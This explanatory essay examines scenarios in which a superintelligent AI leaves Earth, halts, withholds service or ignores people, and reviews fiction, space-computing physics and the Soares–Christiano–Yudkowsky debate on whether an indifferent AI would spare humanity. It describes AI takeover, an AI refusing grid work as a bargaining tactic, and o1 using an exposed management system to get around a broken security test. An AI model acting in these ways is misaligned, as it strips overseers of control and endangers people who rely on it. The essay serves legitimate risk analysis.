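# If superintelligent AI left or ignored humanity: departure, dependence and the loss of technology

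## Four ways people could be left without AI

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about how a powerful system might deceive people, overpower them, or use up the land and energy they live on. A smaller body of work, much of it fiction, considers what might happen if AI left, broke or stopped taking requests after people had come to rely on it for electricity, food and medicine. People might manage well without it, or they might suffer technological regression, a lasting fall in what a society can make, run and repair.

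The terms used here come from the wider debate about AI risk. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. An AI is misaligned if its goals differ from what its makers, or people at large, want. Misaligned AIs range from a system that aims to be rid of humanity to one that puts slightly too much weight on the wrong statistic. An indifferent AI is also misaligned, because it gives human welfare no weight, for or against. It would not go out of its way to hurt people or to avoid hurting them.

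An AI takeover has happened once AI systems effectively control the decisions that matter and people cannot take that control back. Films usually show this as a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also describes a quiet version, in which institutions hand over one decision after another because the AI seems more capable or more reliable. Each handover is reasonable on its own, but eventually nobody has a realistic way to reverse the arrangement. Neither version requires a hostile AI, because badly specified objectives, harmful human use and unsafe incentives can all do great damage without one.

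A fault could stop even a perfectly obedient AI, and an AI that wished people well could still leave. An AI might also take over first and leave later, which would return control to people who were out of practice at exercising it.

### Gone, indifferent, stopped or unwilling

An imaginary country makes the cases easier to tell apart. For twenty years, its AI systems have balanced the electricity grid, routed the food trucks, set the chlorine dose at the waterworks and read the hospital scans.

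**Departure.** The AI moves its activity away from Earth, or out of human affairs, and no longer serves people. For example, over some months it builds spacecraft, loads them with computing hardware and launches them. One morning, grid operators ask for the day's schedule and get no reply. The power stations still work and have plenty of fuel, but the country has lost the AI that decided, minute by minute, which stations should run and at what output.

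**Staying and ignoring people.** The AI keeps its data centres, mines and solar fields, expands them for its own purposes, and ignores people's requests. It could harm people without being hostile to them, for example by building a cooling plant that takes most of the river water farmers depend on. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who study global catastrophic risks, have written about this kind of indifferent AI. Whether people would survive alongside one is disputed.

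**Halting.** The AI stops functioning, perhaps because an update corrupted something or because it reached a conclusion that left it with no reason to act. For example, every waterworks and hospital in a country might run a copy of the same model, and every copy might stop producing output at once. The servers would still have power, and engineers would have the hardware and the code, but they could not find the fault, partly because the AI wrote most of the code. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have considered this scenario.

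**Withdrawal** means that the AI still functions but deliberately stops working for people. The nearest human parallel is a strike. For example, the AI might keep running its own factories and answer when the government calls, but refuse to schedule the power grid, either until it gets something it wants or permanently.

A nurse looking at a blank screen could not tell, at least for the first few hours, whether the AI had halted, refused to work, left, or stayed and begun ignoring people. Each case calls for a different response. After a halt, engineers should try to restart the system or go back to an older version. If the AI is refusing to work, a restart will not help, but bargaining might. If it has left, it no longer competes with people for fuel and land, and it may have left behind machines they can use. If it has stayed but ignores people, it still competes for those resources, and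 anyone who tries to rebuild may find that it has blocked access to them.

The cases also differ in how capable the AI has to be. An AI would plausibly need to be superintelligent to launch itself into space or hold territory against the wishes of every government, but it needs no special ability to halt. A society that depended heavily enough on ordinary AI could lose it to a software fault, and the later steps toward regression could follow.

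### The chain of conditions

Losing AI is not yet a disaster. For the loss to end in technological regression, each of these has to hold:

1. The AI is gone or unhelpful.
2. People are still alive.
3. They cannot run essential services without it.
4. They cannot rebuild in time.

Each link is conditional on the ones before it. Write A for the loss of AI, S for human survival, D for dependence and N for the failure to rebuild in time. The chance of the whole sequence is then

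P(A, S, D and N) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(D | A and S) × P(N | A, S and D)

where the upright bar means "given that". This is the ordinary multiplication rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the links influence one another. Nobody has measured the terms, and a number in any of those slots would be a guess. Sienicki and Sienicki use a shorter version of the same rule, multiplying the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the chance that, given the catastrophe, humanity fails to avoid a permanent loss. They leave it without numbers too.

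The formula is useful because it keeps evidence about one link from being counted as evidence about another. Suppose a study finds that doctors get worse at spotting tumours after a year with an AI assistant. That is evidence about dependence, the third link, but no reason to expect the AI to leave. Similarly, an excellent argument that a superintelligence would prefer to be elsewhere is not evidence about whether a water system's pumps have hand-operated valves. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that in an AI catastrophe, the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation.

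The third link concerns how dependent people would be in a world where an AI had already become able to leave, halt or refuse, and that world is probably not much like the present. People would have found such an AI very useful, so they may have relied on it more deeply than anyone relies on AI now. However, they may also have inherited better tools from it, including factories that run on simpler software and manuals it wrote for human readers. Evidence from today's outages therefore applies imperfectly to that world, and could lead us to either overestimate or underestimate how dependent people would be.

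Time matters at two points in the chain. The first is dependence, which means that people can no longer do a task adequately without AI *in the time available*. A hospital whose staff could relearn a procedure in a year is still dependent if a patient needs it within a week. A fallback, which is a tested way to keep a service running without the AI that normally runs it, breaks the chain here. At the fourth link people have more time, but they have to restore what they need before the stocks run out, the surviving machines wear out, and the last people who remember how things worked die.

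Breaking any one link stops this particular sequence, but it does not make people safe in general. A country that rebuilt its grid could still lose a war over food in the meantime. Anyone can also make a scenario look negligible by splitting it into a chain of enough steps and giving each a modest chance, especially if they forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened. With only four links, this should not be a serious problem, provided that each link's chance is estimated honestly, assuming the earlier ones have occurred.

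### Disruption, regression and existential catastrophe

How bad the result would be is a separate question, and people often confuse the terms for it. A severe disruption can kill a great many people and still be temporary. The imaginary country has had a severe disruption if it goes through a terrible winter of blackouts and then, over three years, trains enough grid operators to do the job by hand. Technological regression lasts much longer, as it would if eighty years later the country's people could run steam pumps and radios but could not make a microchip or most modern drugs.

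An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The idea that extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe goes back to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Sienicki and Sienicki divide these catastrophes into extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no influence over civilisation's direction and no way to regain it.

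Regression is existential only if recovery becomes permanently impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that recovery would take a long time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove permanence. Recovery also need not reproduce present institutions or technologies. They offer no numerical threshold for collapse. Anyone assessing a collapse has to name the functions that matter, measure how far they have declined, and specify in advance what would count as recovery. Extinction needs a further argument, because human populations are scattered and some depend on infrastructure far less than others. That argument would have to show how whatever destroyed the cities' power and water would also reach everyone else.

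Some of the four outcomes would disempower humanity more clearly than others. An AI that stayed and ignored people could disempower them without causing any blackouts, if it made all the decisions that shaped the planet and people's objections had no effect. An AI that left would return control of the Earth to people, but it may also claim everything beyond the Earth. Humanity could then be healthy and prosperous but confined to one planet for ever. Whether it would have lost most of its potential depends on what one thinks that potential was, which engineering evidence can't settle.

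### The idea in fiction

Novelists wrote about this before researchers did. The more common plot about thinking machines is the revolt, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920. Stories in which people lose the machine are rarer, and the best-known ones each cover only part of the sequence from departure to the loss of technology. One is about dependence and the failure to repair. The others are about machines that leave or fall silent, and include little about who would run services such as the waterworks afterwards.

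The dependence story is the oldest. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. The Machine gradually wears out. Forster does not present it as a superintelligence, and it has no plan to abandon anyone. First the music develops a fault, then the bathwater begins to stink, and people complain and get used to it. Then the beds fail to appear. The committee in charge of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, admits that the apparatus itself needs repair. Finally the communication system fails everywhere at once, and then the light and air fail too.

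In Forster's story, nobody can fix the Machine because the engineers who understood all of it died long ago. They left full directions, and their successors each mastered a portion, but "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole." People had also lost their fallback some years earlier, when the authorities abolished the respirators that let them visit the surface, and hardly anyone minded. As things get worse, the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France.

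The third and fourth links both hold for the people in the rooms, and they die, but humanity survives. Kuno, the rebel of the story, has met people living on the surface. As the city falls, he tells his mother, Vashti, that they are waiting "until our civilization stops." She expects some fool to start the Machine again, but he replies that nobody ever will, because humanity has learnt its lesson. Their civilisation ends, and on Kuno's account the survivors regress by choice, not because they are unable to rebuild.

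In Brian Aldiss's "Neanderthal Planet", intelligent machines mostly ignore humanity and then leave. Author Wars' *Neanderthal Planet* page dates the story to 1960, while the SF Encyclopedia's *Aldiss, Brian W* entry dates the collection that includes it, *Intangibles Inc.*, to 1969 and a revised version of the collection, titled *Neanderthal Planet*, to 1970. In a future Manhattan, the machines keep the 19,940 remaining humans on a reserve and pay them little attention unless they stray. A writer named Anderson strays, and the machines question him about a story he has written. Within a week they have vanished. Anderson suspects that humanity was holding them back, since they still spoke English and used human names, and that they have now abandoned all this and become something abstract. In the closing conversation, he and his wife discuss why the machines left, but Aldiss doesn't say how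 the remaining people will get by without them.

The regression happens in the story that Anderson wrote. Settlers on a distant planet lose contact with Earth and slide back to a Stone Age life. Earth had refused to send them sophisticated equipment, to keep them dependent and unable to rebel. Enforced dependence is a recognisable cause of regression, unlike the one Aldiss gives, which is a Neanderthal inheritance that hardship awakens in the settlers.

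Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV", published in English in *Imaginary Magnitude*, contains nearly all of these outcomes. The Pentagon builds Golem as a military strategist, but Golem withdraws from that role when it loses interest in strategy. It moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lectures to invited humans. Then one night it falls silent for good, along with a still more powerful machine called Honest Annie. The hardware stays in place. The electricity meter shows that from about ten past two in the morning Golem drew 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes, and then nothing. Investigators later find internal damage that most of them think was deliberate, apparently to prevent anyone from reviving the machines. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official site, Lem.pl, calls the event an "inexplicable departure from the human world", but the narrator of the afterword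 is less sure. Golem may have set off on some invisible journey, or it may have destroyed itself while trying to become more intelligent. Lem leaves open whether his AI departed or halted, and his characters have no way to find out.

Honest Annie is the clearest example of indifference in any of these works. She leaves people alone as long as they do not disturb her. When a terrorist group tries to blow up both machines, the group's trucks break down, its members fall ill, and four of them finally die in an explosion. The narrator believes Annie arranged this with about as much feeling as a man who swats a fly after chasing it off twice, though he admits the evidence is circumstantial.

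Yet hardly anything happens when the two machines go. Bad bestsellers and worse films follow, a handful of researchers feel bereft, and "the world moved on". The chain breaks at its third link because no hospital or power grid had been relying on Golem.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is gentler but has a similar ending. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the AI operating system on his computer. She and the other operating systems upgrade themselves until they no longer need matter to think, then all leave for a place she says he could not understand. She shows affection for him when she says goodbye. He depends on her emotionally, as his panic shows when she briefly goes offline earlier in the film. After she leaves, he writes a letter to his ex-wife in his own words, then goes up to the roof with a neighbour to watch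 the sun rise over Los Angeles.

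## Why an AI might go elsewhere

In the film *Her*, Samantha tells Theodore that he could not understand where she is going. People who seriously predict that machines will move into space tend to give more ordinary reasons, such as sunlight, raw materials and taxes. The best known are Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose group developed some of the neural networks behind modern AI.

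### Sunlight, rock and vacuum

The argument from energy is the easiest to check. At a summit in Geneva in 2017, Schmidhuber said AIs would realise that "most of the resources are not in our thin film of biosphere", according to captions from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He added, correctly, that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The actual share is about one part in 2.2 billion. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), he makes the same argument about AIs that set their own goals. He thinks they will go to outer space because most of the matter and energy for building more and bigger AIs is there.

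The need for matter is a weaker reason for an AI to leave Earth than it sounds. Jupiter has 318 times Earth's mass, but most of that is hydrogen and helium, which would take a great deal of energy to lift out of Jupiter's gravity. Earth holds about half the rock and metal in the inner Solar System, while the asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. An AI would have reason to use asteroids because their weak gravity would let it carry material away with little energy, and because nobody lives on them.

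Machines also tolerate space far better than people do. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) describes the sunlit vacuum "as benign for mechanics, electronics and optics as it is lethal" to organic chemistry. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he notes that machines have already gone farther and seen more than people, and predicts that as they get smarter, "space will be theirs." Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) argues that the hard part of exploiting the Solar System's resources is keeping people alive, and that machines are far better suited to surviving there.

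The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026) writes in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book on AI, that AI "does best in a cold vacuum", abhors water and "would prefer space", so it has no reason to compete with people for a wet planet. His engineering claims are only partly true. Water is a very good coolant, and many data centres depend on it. A vacuum insulates, like the gap in a thermos flask, so a computer in space can lose heat only by radiating it. Cosmic rays also flip bits and damage chips, and nobody is nearby to make repairs. Still, an unprotected human could not function in space for two minutes, while probes have worked there for decades without repair.

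In Moravec's account, machines leave Earth more because of human voters' decisions than because of their own preferences. He imagines a rich, fully automated Earth where robot companies compete for human customers and pay heavy taxes that support everyone. The companies have human law built into their motives. High taxes on large or dangerous facilities push their research into space, where a small "seed" colony can land on an asteroid and grow by processing local material. When some of the parent companies fail, their space divisions carry on without them. Far from voters and customers, these divisions rarely meet a situation in which the built-in laws apply, and they gradually rewrite themselves. Moravec calls them "Exes", a term he also uses for humans who have given up their legal status and their right to live on Earth in exchange for unlimited self-modification. Some Exes defend territory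 near the planets, and others head for the stars.

None of this requires an AI that dislikes people, or even one that decides to leave. A bankruptcy is enough.

### What people could offer in return

An AI with business elsewhere might still stay in touch if people had something it wanted. Stock thinks that, at least for now, people and the materials they mine for AI are almost the only things Earth has to offer it. He jokes that humans already build power stations and chip factories for AI around the clock and would be hard to improve on as servants. But this reason to stay would last only until robots could do the same work.

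Curiosity about humanity might last longer. Schmidhuber expects AI scientists to be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation, although he guesses that only specialist AI historians will care about the details. These historians would want archives, and perhaps some living people to study, but their research wouldn't require anyone to keep the waterworks running.

The scientist James Lovelock argued that intelligent machines would have a reason to look after the Earth. He had earlier proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a self-regulating system that keeps the planet habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, he predicts electronic beings, or "cyborgs", that think so fast that people seem to them as slow as plants seem to us. The cyborgs would live on Earth, and the Sun's growing heat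 would threaten them as well as us. They would need organic life to help keep the planet cool, so they would want to preserve it, and humanity with it, perhaps as pets.

Lovelock and Moravec disagree mainly about where the machines live. If the machines need Earth, Lovelock's argument has some force, but it gives them more reason to protect life in general than humanity, because forests and plankton do far more than people to regulate the climate. If they can live comfortably in the asteroid belt, an overheating Earth need not concern them. Even Lovelock's cyborgs might not help the imaginary country's grid operators, since they could keep the planet cool without scheduling its power stations.

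### How much cold is worth

Stock's remark about cold has real physics behind it. When a computer erases a bit, it turns two possible states, 0 or 1, into one. That lowers the computer's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, about 300 K, and a tenth of that at 30 K, so a computer at 30 K can do ten times as much computation with each joule.

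But the computer also has to get rid of its heat, and in space it can only do this by radiation. An ideal radiator at a temperature of T kelvin gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Cutting the temperature to a tenth therefore cuts the heat each square metre can radiate to a ten-thousandth.

| | At 300 K | At 30 K |
|---|---|---|
| Least energy to erase one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.9 × 10⁻²² J |
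| Most bits erased per joule | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²¹ |
| Heat radiated per square metre | 459 W | 0.046 W |
| Most bits erased per second per square metre of radiator | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

The heat a radiator can shed scales with T⁴ and the minimum energy per operation scales with T, so the computing speed a radiator can support scales with T³. A computer at a tenth of the temperature is therefore 1,000 times slower with the same radiator. A job that takes the warm machine a day would take the cold one nearly three years, on a tenth of the energy. The cold machine could keep up with 1,000 times as much radiator, but the extra radiator would have to be built.

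Cold conditions therefore suit a patient AI with a limited store of energy and no deadline, but not one with rivals. On Moravec's frontier, a being that fails to keep up with its neighbours is likely to be eaten, and an AI that thinks 1,000 times more slowly than its neighbours would probably fail to keep up.

Two further facts make cold a weaker reason to leave. Today's chips use thousands of times more energy than Landauer's minimum, so improving them could save far more energy than moving them somewhere colder. And the minimum applies to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which could run each step backwards, could in principle avoid most of it at any temperature.

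An AI that wanted cold might not have to go far, because shading itself from the Sun is much easier than moving away from it. The James Webb Space Telescope, only 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, uses a sunshade to keep its mirrors below about 50 K. Without shade, a dark sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 280 K. To reach 30 K, it would have to be about 86 times as far from the Sun, nearly three times as far as Neptune. Sunlight there would provide only 0.18 watts per square metre, compared with 1,361 near Earth.

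### The long migration

The most developed version of the argument from cold concerns aliens. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury try to explain why the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) has found nothing. They argue that advanced civilisations become machine-based, care above all about processing information efficiently, and move to the cold outskirts of the Galaxy, where few astronomers have been looking.

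Ćirković and Bradbury start from the same kT ln 2 and ask how cold an object gets at different distances from the Galaxy's centre. Far enough out, the whole Galaxy looks like a single point of light, so the starlight warming an object falls as 1/R², where R is its distance from the centre. The heat it radiates goes as T⁴, so its temperature falls as 1/√R, and the computing it can do per joule rises as √R. Going four times as far out doubles the computing per joule. The gain stops at about 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Matter also gets scarcer farther out, and they expect this scarcity to set the practical limit.

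The trip to the outer Galaxy need not use much energy. The paper describes small, compact civilisations that could travel slowly as stored information, using nearly all the energy to speed up and slow down. According to its calculations, the gains from better computing would make up for this energy quickly by astronomical standards. Moving outward also takes a civilisation away from the supernovae and gamma-ray bursts of the inner Galaxy. The interiors of giant molecular clouds are also cold, at about 10 K, but the clouds break up within about a million years, which is too soon for civilisations that plan as far ahead as those in the paper.

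However, the paper's figures suggest that most of the gain comes early in the journey. It gives the energy density of starlight near the Sun as 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre, less than twice that of the microwave background. A perfectly black object drifting between the stars in our neighbourhood would absorb both and settle at about 3.5 K. Cooling from there to 2.7 K would improve computing per joule by only about a quarter. This estimate is rough, and real materials would run warmer, but it suggests that leaving the Sun is far more valuable than crossing the Galaxy. The paper also measures efficiency as computing per joule, regardless of speed, and the radiator problem is much worse at 3 K than at 30 K.

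Ćirković and Bradbury assume that advanced civilisations, however different, will all tend to maximise the efficiency of their information processing. They concede that this is the most controversial of their eight assumptions, but argue that a civilisation devoted to pleasure and one devoted to great achievements would both want as much computing as possible. They may be right about civilisations, but a single AI built by a company to do office work might care about something else.

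Their paper also states most bluntly how little people might have to offer. Civilisations built on optimised computing hardware would have "little need for conversations" with minds trillions of times less capable. They might still want to leave younger civilisations alone, because a younger one could find a design that the older minds had missed. An AI with that motive would avoid both harming and helping people.

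### Expanding without vacating

Nearly all the reasons so far are reasons for AI to expand, but people would lose AI only if it also stopped working on Earth, which needs a further reason. Humans spread out of Africa without emptying it, and software can be in two places even more easily. In TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), which covers the Geneva speech, Schmidhuber describes AIs crossing the Galaxy by radio at the speed of light. The signal would deliver a copy while the original kept running at the transmitter.

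Schmidhuber's claim that AIs will go where the resources are is best understood as a prediction about where most AI will eventually be. It could come true even if AI on Earth kept growing. The same is true of Moravec's account, in which Earth is still full of obedient robot companies after the Exes have gone wild. People on Earth lose some research divisions but continue to receive goods.

An AI that left Earth might not stay away. In a 1995 interview with the writer Charles Platt for *Wired*, excerpted by Elon University, Moravec described a region of densely packed machine activity expanding from space back toward Earth. He added, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

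An AI might leave Earth entirely because it wants to keep all its parts close together. Ćirković and Bradbury think an advanced civilisation would resemble a city-state more than an empire, partly because the speed of light makes it hard for a distant part to think together with the rest. A signal from Earth would take about 12 hours to reach an AI 86 times as far from the Sun as we are, so the AI could not balance a power grid on Earth minute by minute. It could leave a simpler local system to do the job, probably with very little effort, but it would have to care enough to do so.

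An AI might also leave as part of a deal. Human governments might insist that powerful AI keep off the Earth, as Moravec's voters do, or an AI might judge that moving out would take fewer resources and be safer than a conflict. This is perhaps the most hopeful reason for a departure, because the two sides could negotiate a handover first. An AI with no such reason to leave could take the asteroids and keep using the Earth as well, and whether it would spare the planet depends on how much it would have to give up to do so.

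### Earth's factories come first

Space industry has to start with equipment from Earth. A seed colony needs rockets, chips, solar panels and robots that can mine and build without help, and the factories that make these things depend on thousands of suppliers. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports that in a 2016 talk, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050. More recently, he said in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) that a "civilization of machines" becomes possible once robots can operate the machines and tools that until now only people could control, and so build more robots.

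Moravec expected general-purpose robots to be at work between 2000 and 2010, and human-class reasoning to follow only in the 2030s. Progress has gone roughly the other way round. AI can already prove theorems, but robots cannot yet run a mine. Until they can, an AI that abandoned Earth's industry would lose supplies it needed, so it would have reason to keep the factories running, along with the power stations and workers they rely on.

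An AI capable of a clean departure would probably leave late, once robots could do nearly all physical work. By then, people might have handed most of that work over to them. If so, the AI would become able to leave at about the time people were least able to manage without it. Any estimate of dependence, the third link in the chain of conditions, has to allow for this timing.

So far, only people are moving computers into space, and they have barely begun. Google launched a test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on a SpaceX rocket on October 1, 2026, and will experiment with it for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). The startup Starcloud raised $250 million in August to build AI data centers in orbit (Deutscher, 2026, *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit*).

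SpaceX has a larger design, a 150-kilowatt, solar-powered satellite that would run AI in low Earth orbit and radiate its heat into space. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes the design and calls its economics unproven. Matching a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground would take almost 6,700 of these satellites. Each would need about 330 square metres of ideal radiating surface at 300 K, but only about 180 at 350 K, ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and Earth. Engineers who want a light satellite therefore have good reason to run the radiators hot, whereas a patient AI in the outer Galaxy would run them cold.

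The commercial motives resemble Moravec's. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place to put AI within 30 to 36 months, or between August 2028 and February 2029. The reasoning, according to Fortune (2026), is that solar panels are five times as effective in orbit, while on the ground there is too little land for them and too much red tape. But these data centres would sell computing to customers on Earth, and replacements for failed chips would have to be sent up by rocket.

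## Would an indifferent AI leave people alive and free to rebuild?

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that did not care about people at all would kill them in the course of getting something else, even though it would not set out to hurt anyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

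### Fuel, darkness and heat

The most literal version of the argument is that an AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not repeated in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. That is roughly right for an average square metre of land. But living things hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon in total, and burning all of them would release some 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 microseconds. Soares replies that the AI can take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, as long as it gets more energy from the biosphere than it uses to collect it.

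One commenter under Soares's post doubts that an AI would bother to strip the life from Antarctica, because it would have a limited number of machines at any given time and taking Mercury apart might be a better use of them. Similarly, many people would like to be rid of ants, but exterminating them isn't worth the effort. Another commenter answers that a capable AI short of machines would build more. People would probably have some time, but the ant argument fails once the AI has no better use for its machines.

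The second danger is that an AI could block our sunlight. An AI gathering as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that catches nearly all of a star's light. There is enough material for one. Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, comes to about 8 kilograms per square metre, less than a typical rooftop solar panel. The collectors would have to radiate most of the absorbed energy as infrared, and some of that would reach the Earth, which might settle at around 280 K (7 °C) rather than freeze over as Soares expects. Most people would still starve, because crops can't grow on infrared.

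In a reply to Soares, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, says he thinks industry wrecking the Earth's climate is a much more important and plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Heat alone could do this. People now use about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI ran its factories on fusion, or on power beamed down from orbit, and used 60 times as much power as people do today, nearly all of it would end up as heat. That would add about 1 per cent to what the planet has to radiate away and warm it by roughly 2 °C. At 600 times today's use, the warming would be something like 20 °C, and much of the world would be too hot to live in. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in a little over nine years.

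The AI might also want the Earth's surface or materials. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe an AI that covers the Earth's surface with solar cells, or launches so many rockets that it spoils the atmosphere. They also point out that water, volcanoes and plate tectonics have concentrated many rare elements into ores on Earth, whereas asteroids are good sources of only some elements. A large enough building project in space might therefore need the Earth's material. Even so, they think an AI is less likely to kill people for their atoms than earlier writers supposed, because living people could be useful to it in many ways.

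### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

A common reply is that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for our small part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out how much the AI would lose by leaving a hole in its Dyson sphere for us. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, and the Sun shines in all directions. The Earth's share of the light is therefore

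πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

With r = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres and d = 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky compares it with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault could afford to give but would refuse.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, insists that the analogy is narrow. Arnault might happily spend $77 on a cookie, but only if he wanted it, and we can infer very little about that from his wealth. Similarly, the size of the Solar System doesn't give an AI any reason to spare the Earth. The analogy refutes the argument from size but doesn't show whether an AI would want people to live.

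Yudkowsky also notes that if an AI did want to keep people alive, it wouldn't need a large Solar System to do it. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or a small fraction of a cent in the Arnault comparison.

Growing food would take more power than that. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the light that falls on them, so growing enough for everyone under lamps would take some 80 terawatts of light, about four times all the power people now use. An AI with a Dyson sphere could easily supply this, but people on a dark planet couldn't. They would survive only if the AI looked after them, and would starve if it later broke down.

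David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a theorem in economics, might seem to guarantee that people could pay for their sunlight. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of these batches. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both gain, although Freedonia is better at making both goods.

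But the theorem compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's resources. Freedonia might do better still by seizing Sylvania's farms, and an AI might get more from $77 of sunlight than from anything people could make with it. Soares points to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Cows have done better, but partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful.

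All this assumes the AI wants more energy than it already has. A superintelligence content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to darken the sky. Yudkowsky thinks companies would keep building after making such an AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that an AI with modest aims might still build an ambitious successor if that were the easiest way to get its work done.

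His evidence that training makes AI ambitious is a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a management system that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the program, which printed the answer. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence. It is weaker evidence that training produces ambition, since o1's task was to find one answer, and it had no further use for the network after that. The commercial argument is stronger, because it requires only that one company build one ambitious AI.

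### How little care would be enough

Christiano agrees that an AI could gain something by killing everyone, but thinks the amount matters. He estimates the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources, mostly from avoiding delay. Keeping the Earth livable would mean building the first factories more slowly or in less convenient places, which Christiano guesses would delay the AI by about a month.

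Delay reduces the resources an AI could reach, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away. A probe that left today could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that limit shrinks by about one light year per year. The volume within reach shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion each year, or one part in 66 billion each month. If that volume were Arnault's fortune, a month's delay would lose him $2.60.

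Even a very slight preference for sparing people could be enough, because doing so would take such a small share of an AI's resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or showing respect to gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that implies an AI would almost certainly not care at all. An AI might also spare people for selfish reasons, for example if it suspects that it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards AIs for sparing their makers.

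He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, most likely through a war between AIs. AIs as a group would lose almost nothing by delaying a month, but a single AI that waited could lose everything to a rival that acted first. He also worries about weaker AIs that kill people to win, and about AIs that dislike humans or particularly want to turn the Earth into a data centre. He thinks an AI is less likely to kill people through pure indifference.

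Soares replied that his post was only about completely indifferent AIs, and that getting an AI to care even slightly is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would come to care a little about something *like* humans, but such an AI might build an improved version of humanity and have no use for the original.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might still change it, just as people who love nature might still eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children. The AI might grant everyone's wishes without safeguards, until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever, or decide that all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes.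 Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations and don't expect any of them in particular.

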